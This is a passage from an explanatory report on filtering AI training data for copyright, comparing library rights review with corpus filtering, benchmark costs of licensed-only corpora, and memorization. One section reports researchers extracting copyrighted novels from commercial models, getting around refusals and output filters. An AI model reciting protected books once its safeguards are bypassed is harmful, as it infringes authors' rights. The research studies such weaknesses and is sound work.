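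When two models make the same mistakes, their agreement hides those mistakes, as in the libraries' double review. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 percent of a million pages. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 180,000 pages and are both wrong on 10,000. If they share 60 percent of their mistakes, they disagree on only 80,000 pages, so they look more reliable, but they are both wrong on 60,000.

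Giving the second reviewer different evidence should help more than using a different model. One model could read the page's footer while another reads the site's terms of service or searches for an older copy of the text. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar when they required both a catalogue entry and a licence statement inside an open-access book. A human second reviewer also helps. EleutherAI found that its people were usually right when they disagreed with AI tools. Human review is feasible for 1,000 websites, but settling disagreements on 8 percent of C5's pages at the libraries' pace would take people more than 900,000 hours.

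### Recording doubt and checking at random

The undetermined category transfers easily, because it is only another value in a database. It would apply much more widely in web corpora than in libraries, because most web pages carry no licence and nobody has investigated them. The RightsStatements.org distinction between "not evaluated" and "undetermined" is therefore worth copying, so that later reviewers know which pages someone has already tried and failed to settle.

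Some dataset builders already exclude works with vague copyright labels. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital collection of texts about living things, labels some works as having no known copyright restrictions, according to the institution that scanned them. EleutherAI left these works out because it did not know how thoroughly the institutions had checked their copyright status.

A library can keep a book closed while its copyright status is undetermined, then open it when someone finds the author's death date. A developer who does the same must store copies of pages it may have no right to use. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* objected to a permanent store of pirated books, but it is unclear how a court would treat a store of pages from the open web. A cautious developer could keep only each page's address, a fingerprint of its text and the evidence about its legal status, but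 the page may be gone by the time that status becomes clear.

Random audits transfer even better, because the number of pages to read barely depends on the size of the corpus. Finding no mistakes in 3,000 random pages is equally good evidence for a corpus of a million pages or a billion. At 4.8 minutes per page, the audit takes one person 240 hours, or six weeks. As with books, the sample should include pages on which every reviewer agreed, and one bad page should prompt a check of its whole site.

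Builders rarely publish such audits, despite their low cost. In January 2025 Baack and colleagues wrote that the Common Pile's team was studying the end-to-end accuracy of its licence detection, but the paper on the finished corpus gives no error rate for the text it accepted.

### Removing a text after training

Libraries that published works of doubtful legal status relied on takedown. HathiTrust could close a book overnight, and nobody could then open it there. Dataset builders can do nearly the same. Programmers can use a search tool to check whether The Stack includes their code, and can have their projects removed by proving through their GitHub accounts that the code is theirs. Baack and colleagues recommend planning for removals from the start, because a builder can find a text only if each document has an identifier. They also acknowledge that old versions of a dataset often stay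 online after the builder has published a corrected one.

A library can withdraw a book, but a developer cannot delete a novel from a trained model, because no part of the model corresponds to that novel. Each training passage slightly changes a great many of the model's billions of numbers, called weights, and later passages change the same weights again. The certain way to remove the novel is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the weights to suppress particular material, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

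A complaint therefore usually affects the next model. The developer deletes the text from its corpus and may block the current model from repeating it. If the developer has released the weights for download, it cannot block other people's copies from repeating the text.

Owners also find it harder to complain about training data. A photographer can search a library's website for a picture. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, compare this with a shop that copies product photographs, where the manufacturer can see the copies on display. An owner whose text has gone into a model may see no copy, because the model can learn from the text without repeating it. A low number of complaints would therefore be even weaker evidence of a good filter than it was for the libraries.

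For these reasons, the policy of publishing and waiting for objections transfers poorly to training, where a developer has to collect objections before training starts. The Michigan library's 90-day notice of supposed orphan works is a better model than takedown. A developer could publish a searchable index of a planned corpus and wait a few months before training on it. This would help owners who know about the index, though most bloggers would never hear of it.

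Baack and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbour" that would give organisations time to correct licensing errors before owners could sue. An organisation could remove the text from a dataset, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a correction for a model already trained on it.

### Searching, reading and training

HathiTrust lets anyone search the text of books whose pages it doesn't display. An AI developer could argue for a similar arrangement, in which it trains on everything and then prevents the model from reproducing protected text.

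The American ruling that allowed HathiTrust's index gives this argument some support, and two judges reasoned similarly about training in the 2025 cases against Anthropic and Meta. The arrangement would also solve the problem of undetermined works, since nobody would need to know a text's status before copying it. Restricting outputs is feasible too, because software can compare a model's answer with an index of the corpus and stop it if a long run of words matches. The EU's code of practice, which also has rules on crawling, asks developers to reduce the risk of infringing outputs. Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026) argues more generally that libraries' experience with Google Books and HathiTrust is a good guide while the US has no AI law.

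The main objection is that a language model, unlike a search index, produces text for people to read. A model can write a travel guide that competes with the guides it learned from without copying a sentence, and an output filter that matches words would not stop it. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the developer lost even though its product did not show users the copied summaries. Ohio State University Libraries note that the trial court also considered the effect on a potential market for AI training data. The HathiTrust judges rejected a similar argument about search fees, but publishers now sell licences for training, so a court would find it harder to call that market hypothetical.

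The separation between searching and reading is also less secure in a model. HathiTrust stores the index and the page images separately, and the search software never sends the images to readers. A model stores whatever it has memorized in the same weights that produce every answer, so the developer has to filter memorized text out of each answer, including translations and close paraphrases. If other courts follow the Munich ruling on song lyrics, storing memorized text in the weights will infringe copyright even if the filter works perfectly.

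Libraries are extending the arrangement to AI more cautiously than developers are. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), the final report of a project to plan a shared collection of texts for AI research, calls HathiTrust a natural partner. In August the Mellon Foundation awarded HathiTrust $5 million to work with Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library on AI services for HathiTrust's collection. The announcement, reproduced in NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), limits the project to lawful, noncommercial uses in the public interest.

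The comparison with HathiTrust is therefore strongest for the copying before and during training. It is weaker for a commercial chatbot, where the outcome depends on how well the developer restricts outputs and on what the answers replace. It gives almost no support to releasing the weights of a model trained on everything, since anyone who downloads them can switch off the output filter.

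## What does the filtering cost in model quality?

A developer who keeps only text with a known legal status gives up much of the web, so the model may know less than one trained on everything. The loss depends on how strict the filter is. Dropping sites whose owners object to AI crawlers removes about 8 percent of a typical web collection, while keeping only public domain and openly licensed text removes nearly all of it. Researchers have measured how both filters affect model quality, mostly with small models.

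### The same model on different text

The cleanest test is to train the same model several times and change only the text. Kandpal and colleagues did this with seven models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens. One used the Comma dataset, their cleaned version of the Common Pile with the frequency of each source adjusted. Three used other corpora meant to be legally safe: the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and KL3M. The other three used collections that include unlicensed text: the Pile, lightly filtered web pages from OSCAR, and FineWeb, which reflects current practice in cleaning web text.

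Every model then took seven multiple-choice tests. ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that best continues an everyday scene. In PIQA, it picks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. CommonsenseQA tests general common sense. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of all seven |
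|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 29 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 35.7 |
| Comma dataset | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.4 |
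| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

The averages here are simple means of the seven scores. Kandpal and colleagues report averages one to two points higher, apparently because theirs still include an eighth test, Winogrande, which they say they dropped.

The model trained on the Comma dataset beat those trained on the other three openly licensed corpora on every test. It tied with the FineWeb model on ARC and led it by 0.4 points on MMLU, though the MMLU result means little because every model scored close to chance. It trailed most clearly on the everyday-knowledge tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, where its margin over chance was only about two thirds of the FineWeb model's on each.

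The Comma dataset also contains some question-and-answer material written to train models on particular tasks, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Without that material, its average score fell only from 39.2 to 38.5.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment for MixtureVitae, training models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. On HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande and OpenBookQA, models trained on their corpus did about as well as those trained on the Comma dataset, and both trailed models trained on ordinary web collections. The two teams chose their sources differently but their models had the same weakness, so the likely cause is the open text itself.

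On average, though, MixtureVitae caught up with FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages. It did especially well on mathematics and code, for which it has many machine-written exercises. It also includes older training tasks that the team rewrote as multiple-choice questions, and practice with that format may explain part of its lead on MMLU.

### Seven billion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, and added Qwen3 8B, a much more heavily trained model, for reference. The table gives selected results from eleven tests. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model gets credit for a problem if any of its ten attempts works.

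| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests | Average without the 2 coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama | 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| StableLM | 1 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
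| **Comma** | 1 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| **Comma** | 2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The 1-trillion-token Comma has the best average in its group, but its lead is too small to matter. Averaging ten saved copies of the model from the end of training raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, which is more than its lead over the next three models. Its lead also comes entirely from the two coding tests. Without them it drops to fifth of six, about a point behind four of the others, which is still a small loss for a model that used no unlicensed text.

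The amount of available text limits this approach. After cleaning, the Common Pile held 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, so the team had to repeat it. To train the 1-trillion-token model, they used many of the smaller sources six times in the main phase and up to twice more in a short final phase. They ran the whole schedule twice for the 2-trillion-token model, making up to 16 passes over some sources. Its average score was 2.7 points higher than the 1-trillion-token model's, but its score on the harder half of ARC fell from 52.8 to 45.8. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

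Qwen3 8B scores far higher than Comma on MMLU and programming, but it trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens and came out later, with newer methods. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the licences. HellaSwag, which tests everyday scenes, is more informative. MPT scored 77.6 after 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text and Qwen3 scored 77.0 after 36 trillion, so more training on web text seems to add little beyond that level. Comma scored 62.6, and a second trillion tokens added less than two points. Its shortfall is probably due to topics missing from its training text, which repeating that text cannot supply.

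### What the surviving text is about

The Common Pile's contents explain much of this pattern. The table shows each kind of text as a share of the cleaned collection, then as a share of the tokens used to train the 1-trillion-token Comma model in its main training phase.

| Kind of text | Share of cleaned collection | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 36% | 4% |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 19% | 34% |
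| Code and programmers' discussions | 17% | 20% |
| Old books | 7% | 2% |
| Government, parliamentary and court documents | 7% | 4% |
| Questions and answers from StackExchange | 5% | 13% |
| Wikis | 4% | 10% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Everything else | 2% | 3% |

The two columns differ because the builders adjusted the mix for quality. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. They used only a quarter of the patents, which are repetitive and oddly worded. Reweighting can reduce the share of patents, but it repeats the better sources more often and cannot add topics that no openly licensed text covers.

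The missing text is mostly informal or commercial writing. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. People who write about knitting or football rarely add an open licence, whereas scientists and officials often publish under rules that require open access or put their work in the public domain.

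The collection has only 0.25 gigabytes of news, about 60 million tokens, which made up 0.04 percent of the training text even after six repeats. The news comes from 20 outlets that use open licences, including Global Voices, the Russian exile site Meduza and Iran's Tasnim News Agency. A model trained on this collection would learn about most recent events from Wikipedia or scientific papers.

The books also leave out most novels from the 1930s to the 1990s, apart from those whose copyrights lapsed. Most of the books are from before 1929, and the newer ones are mainly open-access academic works and textbooks. A model could learn the plot of a 1961 novel from an encyclopedia without ever seeing the novel's prose.

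Some researchers train models only on old text. According to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), TypewriterLM trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares such models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, needed 41 percent more bits for text from after its 1930 cutoff than for earlier text. Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is 2023, needed 42 percent more. Training on old text does not seem to make prediction quality drop more sharply at the cutoff, but the drop comes almost a century earlier.

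### Removing only the sites that object

Opt-out filters remove much less text. To measure the effect on model quality, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the Apertus team's retroactive filter to FineWeb-Edu. The filter, based on the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, removed 8 percent of the tokens. The researchers then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version, using 100 billion tokens each.

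The filtered model averaged 42.8 percent on ten tests and the unfiltered model 42.5 percent. The filtered model's lead comes from Winogrande, where the unfiltered model scored close to chance. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. Both differences are probably noise.

Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered collection, about 4 percent of its tokens, and the average stayed at 42.6. The model did no worse on questions about political claims or changing facts, where news should help most. They suggest this is because other sites republish the articles or report the same facts.

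The filtered model was weaker on facts from tables and lists, and more easily fooled by false statements written to mislead. It also did worse on medicine, because WebMD, Healthline and several medical journals block crawlers. When the team added the blocked medical pages back at the end of a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the score on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a second test with health and science questions rose from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding the pages made no clear difference.

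This filter also changes the mix of topics less than a licence filter does, and partly in the opposite direction. The shares of news and of science and technology fell, but the share of personal blogs rose because few bloggers block crawlers. The filter therefore keeps the kind of everyday writing that the Common Pile lacks.

News may matter more in smaller languages. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in Norwegian, adding newspapers improved results by an average of 6.37 percent over a base model. Nonfiction books improved them by 3.22 percent, while fiction lowered them by 1.40 percent but made the model's writing more varied. Perhaps the effect of newspapers is bigger than in English because there are fewer Norwegian websites to repeat what they report. The English and Norwegian studies also used different models and tests, so this is only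 a guess.

Training on fiction and other books may still help models handle long documents. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models predicted long texts less well when trained without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that its hosts took offline after infringement complaints.

### Is there enough cleared text?

Open text is growing quickly. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile, 3.8 terabytes, dates from 2020 or later. But most of the raw collection is code, and cleaning kept only 260 of the 4,775 gigabytes of code. So the supply of text a developer would want to train on is much smaller than the total suggests. To match Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, a developer would have to train on the cleaned Common Pile about 78 times.

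Languages other than English have much less text that passes a legal filter. The public corpus for GPT-NL contains only 36 billion Dutch tokens, alongside far more English and 232 billion tokens of code. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and records the basis of each document's rights. The documentation is good, but the corpus is less than 1 percent of the size of the cleaned Common Pile and contains nothing written in the past century.

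Licensing deals can supply what open text lacks, particularly news. TNO, the research institute that leads the GPT-NL project, expected archives from more than 30 news titles to double its high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). The publishers are paid, and any that withdraw are still paid until a new version of the model comes out (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026). An industry-wide agreement is easier in a country with a few large publishers than across the English-speaking web.

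Commercially licensed text is usually a small part of a corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose only licensed source of this kind, the Genios corpus, made up 1.3 percent of the tokens in the first phase of training. The rest came largely from open collections of ordinary web pages, so the model does not count as trained on cleared text. Its developers can't publish the Genios text and release only summary statistics about it, so licensing makes a corpus legally clearer but harder for outsiders to check.

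Machine-written text is the cheapest way to fill gaps, and MixtureVitae's results suggest it works well for mathematics and code. But its legal status is disputed, and the GPT-NL team tried to limit this problem. They had excluded Wikipedia, so they used a program to turn facts from Wikidata, a public domain database, into simple Dutch sentences, then had Microsoft's Phi-4 model rephrase them. Van Oort and colleagues admit that the results still read worse than human writing.

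This method makes the facts traceable, but Phi-4 writes the sentences, and its training text included rewritten web pages. Anyone who rejects all machine-written text, as Kandpal and colleagues do, would have to reject these sentences too.

### Larger models

The largest open model with a documented filter is the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model family whose training text was filtered to honour opt-outs retroactively. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that at release it was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests and beat some models whose training text is secret. Training at this scale is evidently possible with a filter that honours opt-outs.

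The result does not show how much the filter lowered the model's quality, because nobody trained a second Apertus on the unfiltered text. The team also changed the model's design and devoted about 40 percent of the training text to languages other than English. Either choice could have raised its multilingual scores by more than the filter lowered them.

GPT-NL is smaller but has a much stricter filter. According to the project's slides, GPT-NL (2026), it has 26 billion parameters and was trained with three passes over about 540 billion tokens. It appears to be the largest model trained only on text that its builders consider cleared, though other teams rejected some of the sources it uses. The slides say it summarises text better than OLMo2, an open American model, and Computer Weekly reports it beats GPT-3, from 2020. Neither source gives scores, and both results are for summarising, where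 the model works from a document it is given.

Van Oort and colleagues designed GPT-NL to explain information from outside sources, not to cover everything on the web, which suits a model trained on cleared text. Gaps in its knowledge matter less for rewriting a government letter in plain language, one of its first trial uses, than for answering questions from memory. Ministries and research institutes have been testing a beta version since February 2026, and according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a public release is expected at the end of the year. In November TNO announced a newsroom trial with the publisher DPG Media, which should be a harder test.

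The effect of a filter on a large model's quality is difficult to predict from small models. Fan and colleagues wrote a quiz from New York Times articles, with four answer choices per question. Their 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored between 27 and 29 percent, barely better than guessing, with or without the newspaper's site in the training text. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored 89.8 percent. The small models' scores were too low to show how much knowledge of the news a filter removes.

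The effect of more training is also unclear. The loss in medicine appeared only in the longer training run, but on a broader test of factual knowledge, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models narrowed with more training. The largest commercial models are trained on far more text, some of it undisclosed, and no public experiment compares one of them with a version trained only on cleared or opt-out-compliant text.

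## What can a model still learn from a filtered corpus?

Benchmark scores measure general ability, so they don't show whether a filtered model has learned text the filter was meant to exclude. Protected material can still reach the model in three ways. The filter may accept a document it should have rejected, such as a novel that someone has reposted under CC BY without permission. A document it rightly accepts may contain protected passages, such as quotations from a novel in a review, or letters and song lyrics filed as exhibits in a court record. Or the model can learn what happens in a novel from an encyclopedia article that copies none of the novel's sentences.

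Better software for recognising licences would wrongly accept fewer documents, but it would leave the quotations in the reviews. It would also leave plot summaries, because copyright protects an author's expression, not facts or a story's bare outline.

### How much text gets through

If 0.1 percent of a one-trillion-token corpus should not be there, that is a billion tokens, or about 10,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. At the same rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the Swiss model Apertus, would contain the equivalent of 150,000 such books.

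Few filters would do so well. In the earlier example, 1 percent of the crawled pages are open and the software finds 90 percent of them. To keep the restricted share of the result down to 0.1 percent, the software could accept only about one in every 110,000 restricted pages.

The filter's mistakes would mostly be web pages, not books. At 1,000 tokens a page, a billion tokens is a million pages by many thousands of writers. All of them count as errors, but a model trained on each page once is unlikely to be able to recite most of them.

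When a corpus is small, training repeats its sources, so each filtering mistake counts several times. If the larger Comma model was trained 16 times on a source that contained a pirated chapter, the effect was the same as if the corpus had held 16 copies of that chapter.

### Reciting books from open models

The best evidence on recitation comes from models trained without a licence filter. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random, and the rest included famous titles, obscure titles and books by the writers suing Meta.

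The researchers cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every 10 characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a window and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

Even if the model gave each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 percent chance, *p*, its chance of producing the whole passage word for word, would be only about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1 percent, or about once in 1,000 attempts. To reach that level, the model has to give the correct tokens an average chance of about 87 percent, which it almost never does for 50 tokens in a row of text it has not seen.

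By this measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, with 70 billion parameters, had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The share varied greatly between books. The table shows how much of each of two books lies within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

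| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Books3 was in the training text of all three models, so presumably both books were too. Most of the 200 books gave results like those for *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized several almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. When Cooper and colleagues gave it the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, 50 tokens at a time. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

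### Reciting books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse to recite books and block answers that match protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards work. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to get 13 books out of four commercial models. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the US, and most were titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. The researchers supplied only the beginning of each book and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals.

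The score counts only runs of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and come in the right order. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest run, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
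| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more text by restarting from later chapters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and all four models failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance that is also in Books3. They also failed on a novel published at the end of July 2025, as expected, because it came out after their training.

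None of these models is current, and the companies may have improved their safeguards since. The experiment still shows that refusals and output filters can hide memorized text without removing it. A developer who relies on them is trusting that nobody will find a way past them. Keeping the text out of the corpus avoids that risk because the model never memorizes it.

### Why a few copies of a famous book matter more

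A model is more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in training, because the small changes each copy makes to the model's weights accumulate, while later text mostly overwrites the change from a single copy. Larger models also memorize more, and Cooper and colleagues found that, among Llama models of similar size, newer versions had usually memorized more than older ones.

Repeating a passage in the training text increases how often a model recites it by much more than proportionally. Nikhil Kandpal and two colleagues reported in 2022 that models generated passages occurring ten times in their training text about 1,000 times as often as passages occurring once. If that ratio held for whole books, ten copies of one novel would lead to about 100 times as much recitation as single copies of ten novels of the same length. The exact ratio may be different for today's larger models.

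Filter errors also let in famous books more often than obscure ones. Suppose pirates have posted a bestseller on 20,000 web pages and an obscure novel on one, and a filter wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pirated pages of either book. About 20 copies of the bestseller would get into the corpus, while the obscure novel would have a 0.1 percent chance of getting in. A model trained on that corpus may learn to recite the bestseller.

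Removing duplicates after filtering would reduce the 20 copies to one if they were identical. In practice they would differ in formatting, and some would be single chapters or long extracts, which software for finding near-identical documents tends to miss. Some builders also remove only some of the duplicates. Van Oort and colleagues removed them within each collection of the GPT-NL corpus but not between collections, and they note that three collections of Dutch government documents may contain the same texts. Repeating those texts does no legal harm because they are free to use, but any protected passage inside them would be repeated too.

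This suggests that a developer with limited time should first check the corpus for the few thousand best-known books, songs and articles. If the filter misses a million different blog posts that make up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the memorization risk is smaller than if it misses repeated copies of the same ten novels that make up 0.001 percent.

### Quotations in documents that belong there

Cooper and colleagues tested one model, Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training text did not include whole copyrighted books. It is the closest in their experiments to a model trained on cleared text, though its corpus did include ordinary web pages. When tested on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a 2017 book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorized, Phi 4 could reproduce passages in only four small areas. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack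 Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which almost certainly appeared elsewhere in its training text.

Coates did not write those passages, but the same thing happens with an author's own words. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. A model could therefore learn the best-known parts of a novel even if its developer excluded the book itself from the training data.

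Quotations can repeat a novel's passages many times in a filtered corpus while making up very little of its text. Suppose a novel has 20 famous passages of 100 tokens each, and 1,000 openly licensed essays each quote two of them. Each passage appears 100 times on average, but the quotations total only 200,000 tokens, or 0.00002 percent of a trillion-token corpus. An audit that measures errors as a share of the corpus would not detect them.

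The quotations are often lawful in the criticism where they appear, since many countries allow critics to quote. It is less clear that a model may repeat the same lines without the criticism. A novelist probably loses little from this, but a few quotations may add up to an entire song or short poem, so the Munich ruling on lyrics is awkward even for a developer who uses only licensed text.

HathiTrust dealt with inserts by keeping the whole book closed. A corpus builder who did this with every document containing a quotation would lose most reviews, scholarship and court opinions. A more precise approach is to keep the document but stop the model from learning the quoted words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, developed a similar method for filtering by subject. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained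 to predict them. In the other, a neutral marker replaces them. Nobody seems to have tried this for copyright. Software could find many quotations from their quotation marks or indentation, but these don't show which quotations are in copyright, so it would also filter out the Bible and Shakespeare.

### Knowledge that no licence covers

A model that doesn't reproduce a book's words may still have learned much of its content. Ahmed and colleagues recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 by their measure. But the model continued the opening with its own scene in which Ser Waymar fights the Others in the snow while Will watches, as in the original. The researchers often saw such retellings in all four models, though they did not measure them.

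GPT-4.1 may have been trained on the novel, so this doesn't show what a filtered model would do. A model trained only on open text would have the names and events from Wikipedia and fan encyclopedias. It could summarise the plot and probably write a passable scene with the same characters. Anyone may legally write a short summary, but in 1993 a US appeals court held that a book retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in great detail infringed copyright. A model can therefore produce an infringing retelling even if the filter made no errors.

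Kyrychenko and colleagues say automated filters do several things badly, including separating protected wording from facts and protected works from legitimate quotations. Even perfect separation would not help a newspaper that objects to readers getting its reporting from a chatbot, because the model could still learn the facts from other sites that restate them in their own words, as the experiment that removed news publishers suggested.

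Legal status is also a poor guide for a laboratory that wants to keep a subject out of its models. Rathi and Radford trained models on data filtered to remove medical text, then taught them medicine using papers from the Common Pile that had passed a legal filter.

### Experiments that filtered by subject

Researchers have tested how much a model learns from the text left after filtering, but only for filtering by topic. They remove text on a dangerous or sensitive topic, train a model on the rest and then test what it knows about that topic.

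*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from training data. No labelled examples existed, so the team had language models write harmful and harmless documents and tested its classifiers on those. The classifier they chose had an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model's margin over chance fell by only a third. Its scores on ordinary tasks did not drop significantly.

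A classifier based on a larger model had scored better, at 0.96. But when the team added it as a second step, the filtered model showed slightly more knowledge of the hazardous subject than an unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents they had written for the test. A licence detector that does well on pages its builders made up, or picked because the licence was clear, may also do much worse on the web.

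In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect by removing more text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist. According to EleutherAI's short account of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms and the team searched more than 400 million documents. The filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a trained classifier, which cleared about half of them.

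The filtered models scored at chance when judging each answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but this may not show knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, but the models learned little of it.

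Those 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the original training text, similar in size to the 0.1 percent residue. The comparison is encouraging for anyone worried about a small residue, but it concerns a broad scientific field. If all 305 million tokens came from a single novel, the model would train on about 3,000 copies and would presumably learn to recite it.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. On test documents, their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and their token classifier had 0.89. If the token classifier wrongly flagged as many tokens as it missed, it missed about 11 percent of the medical tokens.

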